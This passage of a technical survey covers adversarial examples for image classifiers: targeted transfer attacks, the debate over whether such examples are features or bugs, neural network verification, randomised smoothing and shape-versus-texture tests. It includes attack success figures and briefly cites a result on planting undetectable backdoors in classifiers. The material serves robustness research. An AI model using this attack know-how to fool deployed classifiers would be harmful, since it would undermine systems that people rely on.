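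Attacks that aim for a particular label are more informative than those that accept any wrong label, because a model choosing among a thousand classes would rarely pick the attacker's label by accident. One such attack succeeded on 100% of images on ResNet-50, but on 6.2% on VGG-16 and 0.9% on ViT. A better one, which learns which image transformations to use, reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT, rates too high to be explained by damage to the images.

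Even a targeted attack that transfers does not show where the weakness comes from or that the models work alike internally. The two four-pixel classifiers, for example, have different weights but fail on the same image. A failed transfer does not show that two models have different weaknesses either, since the attack may have overfitted to the surrogate. To explain transfer, researchers have had to change the training data or the training method and observe how transfer changes.

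### Learning from wrongly labelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the shared weakness comes largely from the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the class:

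E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over images. A feature is robustly useful if it still correlates with the class after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose one feature has an average correlation of 0.8 with the correct label, and an attacker can lower it by 0.1. Another has an average correlation of 0.5, and an attacker can lower it by 2. The first feature is robust. The second is useful on ordinary images, but an attack can lower its correlation to −1.5, so it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both.

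Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks rely on such fragile features with the following experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Assign each training image a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as moving every image to the next class in the list.
3. Change the image slightly, by an L2 distance of at most 0.5, so that the network gives it the new class.
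4. Label the image with the new class, although to a person it still shows the old one.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

They also ran it on a reduced version of ImageNet. The new networks had the following accuracy on ordinary test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
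| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule, which labels each altered picture with the next class in the CIFAR-10 list, makes the stricter test. "Deer" follows "cat" in the list, and "dog" follows "deer", so the training pictures labelled "deer" show cats with a faint change, and the pictures that show deer are labelled "dog". A network that learned only from visible shapes would call an ordinary deer a dog and get almost every test image wrong. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned something about deer from the faint changes.

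Ilyas and colleagues concluded that these changes contain patterns that predict the class but are invisible to people, and that ordinary networks depend on these patterns. This also offers an explanation of transfer. Networks trained on the same kind of data are likely to pick up the same fragile patterns, so a change that flips a pattern for one network flips it for others. To test this, they trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from these images.

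In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same activations for both in its last hidden layer. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a partly robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and measured 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, against 3.7% after training on the original images. At 8/255, training on the adjusted pictures was much less effective than adversarial training, with robust accuracy of 2.0% against 61.6%.

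### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Critics first asked whether the new networks had learned only from fragile patterns. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that an attack also shifts robust features slightly towards the new class. With random labels, nothing else in those features predicts the label, so a network can learn from the small shift. Goh trained a linear classifier on robust features alone, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 23.5% with the random labels, well above chance, and 6.81% with the fixed-rule labels, below chance. The 63.3% figure for random labels therefore overstates what fragile patterns contribute, but the 43.7% figure for fixed-rule labels is not inflated in this way.

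Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* suggested another explanation, that the new network partly copies the old one by learning from its answers, even when they are wrong. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that the result holds across different network designs, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It could be copying features, which they said was their own hypothesis, but this would help on ordinary images only if the features were useful there.

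In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples designed not to carry patterns that other networks also respond to. His attack changed an image so that one network moved towards the new class while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting weights, still predicted the correct class. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for examples made with ordinary projected gradient descent.

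He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these adversarial examples. The network trained on them scored 2.5% on ordinary test images, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on ordinary adversarial examples made at the same budget. The first network scored 75.9% when graded on the shifted labels, where "dog" is the right answer for a deer. It had learned the visible shapes but nothing useful from the adversarial changes.

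Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data allows a robust classifier. In his toy problem, every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the noisy labels gave a different prediction for almost every test image after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the fragility came from overfitting to the wrong labels.

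Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, and that fixing a network's flaws would not remove those. They saw Nakkiran's non-transferring examples as support, because networks trained on them learned nothing useful.

### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples are of Nakkiran's kind, which they call adversarial bugs. They trained four copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output on the original image with their output on the altered one. They scaled the difference so that 1 is typical of two ordinary images from the two classes involved, and 0 means that the copies did not react. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.1 was:

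| Budget | Share below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At the usual perturbation budget, nearly every adversarial example that a standard attack finds also fools the retrained copies. Flaws specific to one network matter mainly at very small budgets.

The method classifies an adversarial example as a bug if it fails to affect the copies, so it cannot by itself show that bugs do not transfer. As a separate check, Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured adversarial examples, as they had done with the training images. About 95% of the ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label, but about 86% of those built not to transfer went back to the correct one. A training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights also cut the share of bugs at a perturbation size of 1/255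 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not increase the size of the change needed to flip the shared patterns, so vulnerability to bugs and vulnerability through shared patterns can vary separately.

### Do the patterns help outside the original task?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the fragile patterns are useful outside ordinary training with labels. They built one version of CIFAR-10 from the features of an ordinary classifier and another from those of a robust one. They trained networks on each version, either with labels or by one of three methods that use no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned.

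Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on natural images, then took the lowest of the four results as the score. The robust version scored 0.791 and the fragile version 0.307. They concluded that fragile patterns are shortcuts that work for one kind of training, not real features of the images.

This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does not refute it. Their definition requires only that a pattern correlate with the label, and the patterns do help networks that learn from labels. A network trained to fill in missing patches may ignore a faint pattern in the picture because the pattern does not help with that task.

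### Rival explanations of transfer

Djilani and colleagues list at least ten theories of why adversarial examples transfer. Several concern geometric similarities between the models, which may have gradients that point in similar directions, decision boundaries that lie in similar places, or overlapping directions that fool them. Others concern the surrogate or the attack, such as the claim that examples made on simpler models transfer better. Researchers have also found that examples transfer better between two networks when the geometry of their features is more similar.

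Many of these theories are compatible with the one from Ilyas and colleagues. If two networks rely on the same fragile pattern, their gradients will tend to be similar because both react to it. The shared pattern would then explain the similar gradients that let an attack carry over from one network to the other.

The main competing explanation for transfer is that networks share flaws because their designs or training procedures are alike, whatever the data contain. Training a new network on relabelled adversarial examples that transfer well can distinguish the two explanations. If the examples transfer because of predictive patterns in the data, the new network should do well on ordinary images. If they transfer because of shared flaws, the changes carry no information about the class, and the network should learn nothing useful from them. The results with five designs suggest that transfer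 comes from patterns in the data. Nakkiran's examples don't help distinguish the explanations because he built them not to transfer. The strongest evidence for shared flaws would be a set of examples that transfer widely but from which a new network learns nothing useful.

Shared training data does not fully explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Li and colleagues found that the examples transferred easily between three different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even when both were ResNet-50s trained on the same images. The training task also affects which of the available patterns a network relies on.

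## What can be proved with and without the weights

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while proofs give a lower bound. An evaluator who has the weights can prove that a particular network resists every input change within a budget. An evaluator who can only send queries can prove much less about that network, and the strongest query-based proof applies to a modified version of it.

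### What random queries prove

Suppose an evaluator makes 10,000 copies of an image, each with random noise added, and the classifier labels every copy correctly. If the classifier failed on a fraction p of such copies, the chance of seeing no failure would be (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. The evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the classifier fails on less than about 0.03% of noisy copies. When no failures are seen, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries. The evaluator does not need the weights to calculate it, and it holds for any classifier.

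The limit applies only to copies drawn in the same way, and an attacker does not choose changes at random. For the linear score with 3,072 inputs, random changes switch the label about once in 200 million tries, so 10,000 random tests will almost certainly find no failure. Yet a much smaller change in the right direction is enough to switch the label.

Choosing samples more carefully helps mainly when the network has few inputs. SobolBox, an entrant in an annual competition for programs that prove properties of neural networks, uses only a network's inputs and outputs. It spreads samples evenly over the permitted range, searches near the most extreme outputs for more extreme ones, and returns "proved" if the range of outputs it finds rules out a violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition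 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists its results. SobolBox answered all 32 questions correctly on one set of networks with two inputs. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, it answered 157 of 186 questions correctly and none wrongly. On a set of image-generating networks, also with five inputs, the organisers penalised two of its 21 answers. On networks with 792 inputs, it found all eight counterexamples but proved none of the 64 true properties.

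### Passing bounds through a network

With the weights, an evaluator can calculate what a network does to a whole range of inputs at once. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a small network with two inputs:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the input (1, 0.5) the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Suppose that the label stays correct as long as f is above 0.7, and that an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lowest and a highest value at every step:

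1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and x₁ − x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. f lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

These bounds do not prove that f stays above 0.7. But f can't reach 0.6, because x₁ would have to be 0.9 in the sum and 1.1 in the difference. Interval propagation stores only the two ends of each range, so it loses the fact that the sum and the difference share the same x₁.

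Linear bound propagation keeps the formula in terms of the inputs. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged here, so f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. This range is exact and proves that f stays above 0.7. The interval range was correct but too wide to prove this, so a failed proof is not evidence that the network is vulnerable.

The calculation is harder when a ReLU can switch between its two states. If each input can change by up to 0.3, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so its ReLU can be zero or positive. The linear method replaces that ReLU with the straight line from (−0.1, 0) to (1.1, 1.1), which is never below it. This gives a lower bound of 0.35 for f, compared with −0.2 from interval propagation and a true minimum of 0.40.

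To close the gap, a verifier can split the problem into two cases. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, f = 2x₂, which is at least 0.40. If it is negative, f = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. Together the cases prove that the minimum is exactly 0.40. This procedure, called branch and bound, can answer any question about a ReLU network given enough time, but each further split can double the number of cases, so the verifier often runs out of time.

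### What verifiers can handle

In the competition, each question specifies a network, a range of inputs and a property, such as the label staying the same. A tool has to prove the property or return a counterexample before a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It won again in 2026, against 12 other tools on 30 benchmarks, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Some of its 2026 results on classifiers were:

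| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

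The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verifiers left the most questions unsolved on the smallest networks in the table, even with a budget of only 1/255, partly because vision transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The questions about VGG-16 ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so the 18 proofs do not mean that verifiers can handle every network of that size.

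The benchmarks' designers chose the images, so the share of questions proved doesn't estimate a classifier's robustness. They removed images that were easy to prove robust from the CIFAR-100 set. For the transformers, they removed images with known adversarial examples and images that a simple linear method could prove robust. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs projected gradient descent and then linear bounds without splitting, found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100, as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved no images robust. On the malware classifiers, it solved 149 of the 150 questions.

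One of the 2026 benchmarks uses networks that had undergone certified training, which uses bounds on the worst outputs during training so that proofs become easier. Its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no change within the budget alters the label. The figures are in per cent:

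| Images and L-infinity budget | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

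Certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, because the network may or may not be robust on the images that timed out. At 2/255, true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard CIFAR-10 network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The standard network has higher certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so it may not be more robust.

At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%, while the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 75.28% accuracy under attack. These figures come from different models, so the gap does not measure how much an attack overstates robustness. Much of the gap arises because certified training lowers accuracy, to about 57% even on unchanged images.

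### How far to trust a verifier

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the 2026 main track, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

A verification tool's errors are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. ACT returned "proved" for all 200 transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and the transformer set contains almost no images that would reveal a false proof. To help catch such errors, one benchmark includes hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find.

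Rounding also makes verification harder, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the deployed network rounds at every step. An output very close to the decision boundary can therefore fall on either side of it. Ladner and colleagues used one fixed software version to check counterexamples, which makes the results repeatable but does not remove the problem. They also hope to eventually require tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

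### Networks built to be easy to prove

Another approach is to design the network so that a single calculation gives the certificate. The Lipschitz constant K of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. If a score exceeds its threshold by m, no input change smaller than m ÷ K can lower it to the threshold. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on K for the whole network.

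For the two-input network, under the L2 distance, the first layer has a Lipschitz constant of √2, ReLU has 1 and the final subtraction has √2, so K is at most their product, 2. The output of 1 exceeds the threshold of 0.7 by 0.3, which certifies a radius of 0.3/2 = 0.15. This radius is exact here, because f falls to 0.7 when x₂ drops from 0.5 to 0.35. In most networks the product is far larger than the true K, because the change that one layer stretches most is not the one that the next layer stretches most.

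*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this looseness by using orthogonal weight matrices, which leave all distances unchanged. Most earlier networks of this kind were small because keeping the matrices orthogonal during training took a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues found an update method that takes less, and trained models with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, their largest models reached 41.2% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255, with 57.0% accuracy on unchanged images, and 22.4% at a radius of 1, with 41.0% on unchanged images.

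The smaller radius, spread evenly over all the values of a 224-pixel-wide colour photograph, allows each value to change by only about a tenth of one brightness step. These certificates are deterministic, but they are available only for networks built for the purpose.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only queries and works with any classifier. The evaluator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, asks the original classifier to label each copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. This voting procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. If the winning class receives a share p of the votes, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

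R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the original classifier labels everything on one side of a flat boundary "cat". If 90% of the noisy copies fall on that side, the image is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the boundary. Moving the image 0.64 towards the boundary leaves half the copies on each side and ties the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no classifier with the same vote can lose its majority after a smaller change.

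*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly stronger form of the theorem that also uses the runner-up's share of the votes. If the runner-up has only 5%, with the rest spread over other classes, the radius in the example grows from 0.64 to 0.73.

The evaluator must estimate p from a sample, so the sampling bound applies here too. If all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least 99.97% with 95% confidence, which certifies a radius of about 1.7 at σ = 0.5. These queries therefore bound what an attacker can do to the smoothed classifier, though they give no information about the best attack on the original one. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise.

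### What the smoothed certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that deploys the original one has no guarantee. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy lies at an L2 distance of about 28 from the image, more than 40 times the certified radius of 0.64. Almost no copies land inside that radius, so the original classifier could mislabel every image within it, including the unaltered one, without noticeably affecting the vote.

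Queries cannot provide a general robustness guarantee for the original classifier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can plant a weakness that no efficient set of queries detects.

Smoothing works well only if the original classifier can recognise noisy images. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, can help by removing most of the noise before each query. Hedayatnia and colleagues also trained the classifier further on the denoiser's worst mistakes. The table compares the two versions on ImageNet, with certified accuracy in per cent at each L2 radius.

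| Classifier after the denoiser | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Trained further on hard cases | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

The results in the upper row require only queries to the classifier, while the further training requires its weights. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested just 100 images, so each figure could be off by about 10 percentage points. Even so, the 54% at a radius of 1 is well above the 22.4% of the billion-parameter networks that Hu and colleagues designed so that their robustness could be proved. But smoothing used 10,000 noisy copies per image for each certificate and allowed a 0.1% chance of error.

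Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. They start from a smoothed ImageNet classifier that needs 2,000 passes per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. At a radius of 0.14, it certifies 70.1% of images, and it both certifies and correctly labels 56.1%. Their method replaces the 1,950 passes with one pass and a rule that takes little computation, and they use unlabelled images to set how strict the rule is. The rule approves 56.1% of images, whether or not their labels are correct.

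This rule guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of future images will be both approved and wrongly relabelled by an attacker. It does not certify any particular image, and the rate can exceed 5% if the choice of examples is unlucky. The guarantee may be enough for a service that handles millions of routine images, but not for one where an attacker needs only one success.

### What a proof reveals about the inside

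When a verifier finds that a network is vulnerable, it returns an ordinary adversarial example, which shows no more about the cause than one found by an attack. The bounds it computes are more informative because they cover every unit. In the two-input network with changes of up to 0.3, only the unit that computes x₁ − x₂ can switch, and it accounts for the whole gap between the bound of 0.35 and the true minimum of 0.40. In a larger network, an evaluator can list the units that can switch and measure how much each one loosens the final bound. Smoothing doesn't provide such a list because it uses only the votes.

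A loose bound shows where the proof is difficult, which may not be where the network is sensitive. Relusplitter, a tool that generates test cases for verifiers, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that can switch. The two-input network can illustrate the idea. Within the range of ±0.1, the first unit's output can be replaced by

1.5 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − x₁ − x₂)

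which always equals x₁ + x₂. The network's outputs are the same for every permitted input, so its sensitivity is unchanged. But both new units can switch, and the best lower bound from the linear method falls from 0.8 to 0.7. A threshold of 0.75, which was provable at once, now needs a split. An evaluator who blamed the two new units for the network's sensitivity would be wrong.

Tight bounds can describe sensitivity more fully than a gradient, which gives the slopes only at a single point. The formula f = 2x₂ holds over the whole permitted range, so the output there depends only on x₂. The bound does not explain why training would produce two units whose responses to x₁ cancel, or what those units represent in the rest of the network.

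## What controlled inputs show about how a classifier decides

An evaluator can test a hypothesis about what a classifier uses by choosing a change to the input in advance, whereas the attacks described so far search for any change that causes an error. If a model seems to recognise animals by their fur, the evaluator can smooth away the fur in a photograph, keep the outline, and see whether the label changes. Ilyas and colleagues applied the same idea to training by using slightly altered, wrongly labelled images. Testing a trained model this way requires only its outputs, and evaluators can show people the same images for comparison.

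### Shapes with the wrong texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or surface texture. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. The set has 1,280 images from 16 everyday classes. All four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so they could recognise each cue on its own.

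Ten volunteers saw each image briefly and clicked on one of the 16 classes. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each cue, leaving out answers that matched neither.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

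Geirhos and colleagues also tested images with only one cue. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and edge drawings, which fits the idea that they need texture. But networks often fail on images unlike their training photographs, and silhouettes are very unlike photographs. A conflict image, such as a cat with elephant skin, gives clearer evidence because its shape and texture belong to different classes. If the network answers "elephant", it has used the skin texture.

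They then tested where the preference comes from by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape in 81% of its decisions, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The two networks have the same design, so the training images must account for the difference. The network trained on repainted pictures was also more robust to almost every distortion tested, although it did worse on blurred images.

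### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, re-examined this experiment and found three faults in its design:

- The texture images also contained colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that matched the "texture" may have come from either.
- Style transfer covered the whole picture with the texture, including the background, while the shape cue came only from the object. Convolutional networks add up evidence from every position, which gave texture an advantage.
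- The volunteers answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Their broader objection is that a conflict test measures which cue a model prefers, and a model may prefer a cue that it does not need. Suppose a classifier gives an animal 2 points for a matching outline and 3 points for matching skin texture. It will always call a cat with elephant skin an elephant, by 3 points to 2. But it will still recognise an ordinary cat if either cue is missing, because no other animal scores any points. A conflict test would therefore show a complete preference for texture, even though the classifier can recognise ordinary cats by outline alone.

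Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered images. They altered 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 classes in four ways. A filter smoothed away fine surface detail but kept most edges. Cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles destroyed the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also broke up the parts of the object. Converting the picture to greyscale removed the colour. Twenty people classified the same images by clicking on class names instead of icons.

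| | Texture smoothed | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape, meaning the parts of an object. Modern training reduced this dependence considerably. CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, came closest to the human results.

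The conclusion changed partly because the two tests measure different things. The conflict test shows which cue a model follows when two disagree, and the removal test shows how much performance it loses without one of them. The two studies also used "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has what Burgert and colleagues would call a local shape. Some of the networks' "texture" answers in the first study may therefore have been responses to local shape.

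The finer shuffle provides the strongest evidence against a pure texture account. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its surface detail, so a network that needed only texture should have kept most of its accuracy. The claim that local shape matters most is less secure, because the alterations removed unequal amounts of each cue. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left only 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that shuffling also creates false edges between the tiles, which could themselves confuse a network.

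The same design gave different results for other kinds of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on medical and on satellite images. Most of the medical networks lost a lot of accuracy when colour was removed, and the satellite networks depended more on texture than the others did. As in the experiment with repainted pictures, what a network depended on varied with its training data.

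### Filtering by spatial frequency

Shape and texture are hard to separate cleanly, but spatial frequency has an exact definition. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns. Broad stripes, or low frequencies, carry gradual changes in brightness, and fine stripes, or high frequencies, carry sharp edges and small details. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes the usual filter:

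1. Apply the Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each wave pattern, and arrange the results with the lowest frequencies in the centre.
2. Keep the values inside a central square and set the rest to zero. This is a low-pass filter. A high-pass filter does the opposite.
3. Apply the inverse transform to get an image again, treating each colour channel separately.

*Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017) notes that natural photographs have most of their energy in low and medium frequencies, so people can still recognise objects after considerable filtering. A network that fails on the filtered images probably depends on detail that people don't need.

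In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 18.6% accurate on severely low-pass filtered images. A network trained to be sensitive mainly to low frequencies reached 78.3% on the same images, so they still contained enough information to identify most objects. An adversarially trained network scored between the two. On ImageNet, a milder filter reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by about 7% and the low-frequency network's by about 1%.

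This shows that the ordinary network's accuracy depends on high frequencies. It does not show whether the network uses fine detail to identify the class, or whether removing that detail disrupts units that would otherwise respond to the broad outline.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) uses a complementary test that adds a single wave pattern of fixed strength to the test images and records the error rate. Repeating this for every frequency maps how sensitive the model is to each one. The two tests can disagree, as the conflict and removal tests did, because adding more of a frequency can cause mistakes even if the model does not need that frequency.

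### Different images that a model treats as the same

Besides searching for small changes that alter a classifier's answer, as in an attack, an evaluator can search for large changes that leave it the same. Researchers call the resulting inputs metamers, a term from the study of colour vision, where physically different mixtures of light can look identical to people. *MAME* (2025) notes that scientists learned from such matches that people do not sense the wavelengths of light directly.

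The four-pixel classifier has many metamers, which are different images that produce the same logits. The original cat image, with pixel values 0.55, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.50, is an almost even grey. An image with values 1.00, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.10 is half bright and half dark, but both give logits of 1.10 and 1.00. The logits therefore don't depend on how brightness is divided between the first and third pixels, or between the second and fourth.

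*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) explains that in larger networks, researchers usually match images by their activations at a chosen layer instead of by their final scores. If two images give the same activations there, the layers after it cannot distinguish them. Matching activations requires white-box access. An evaluator who sees only the outputs can look for images with equal scores. Such images show that the classifier ignores a difference between them, but not at which layer that difference is lost.

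*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the best-known experiment, which Feather and colleagues published in 2023. They made metamers for more than a dozen image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. People could recognise some of the images matched at early layers, but those matched at late layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance on them. Of the training methods tested, adversarial training made the metamers easiest to recognise, but a gap between people and the networks remained.

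The result depends partly on how researchers search for the images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients and tested the images on other networks instead of people. For late layers of ordinary networks, the other networks recognised these images far more often than gradient-based metamers, even though the metamers were much closer to the original images. One metamer proves that a model ignores a particular difference, but a collection of metamers may not be typical of all the images the model treats alike.

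### Two networks that no query can separate

Experiments that compare only inputs with outputs cannot distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input, such as the one-unit and four-unit versions of the four-pixel classifier. In the following pair, the networks even share a unit, but it has a different effect in each:

- Network A: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
- Network B: x + 2·ReLU(−x)

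Networks A and B both return |x|, the absolute value of x. Network A has one unit for positive inputs and another for negative ones. Network B passes x straight to the output through a skip connection, which bypasses the units, and uses a single unit to correct the result when x is negative. No queries can distinguish the two networks, and their gradients with respect to x are the same wherever those gradients exist.

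Switching off the ReLU(−x) unit, which they share, does distinguish them:

| Input | A | B | A, unit off | B, unit off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

At x = −3, both networks return 3. In network A, the unit supplies the whole answer, so the output falls to 0 when the unit is switched off. In network B, the rest of the network gives −3 and the unit corrects it, so the output becomes −3 when the unit is switched off. The two networks therefore return 3 for different reasons, and their outputs cannot show which reason applies to which network.

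### Recovering weights from queries

Precise queries reveal almost all the internals of some networks. A ReLU network is linear except where a unit switches on or off. At those points, the slope of its output changes in a way that depends on the weights of the unit that switched.

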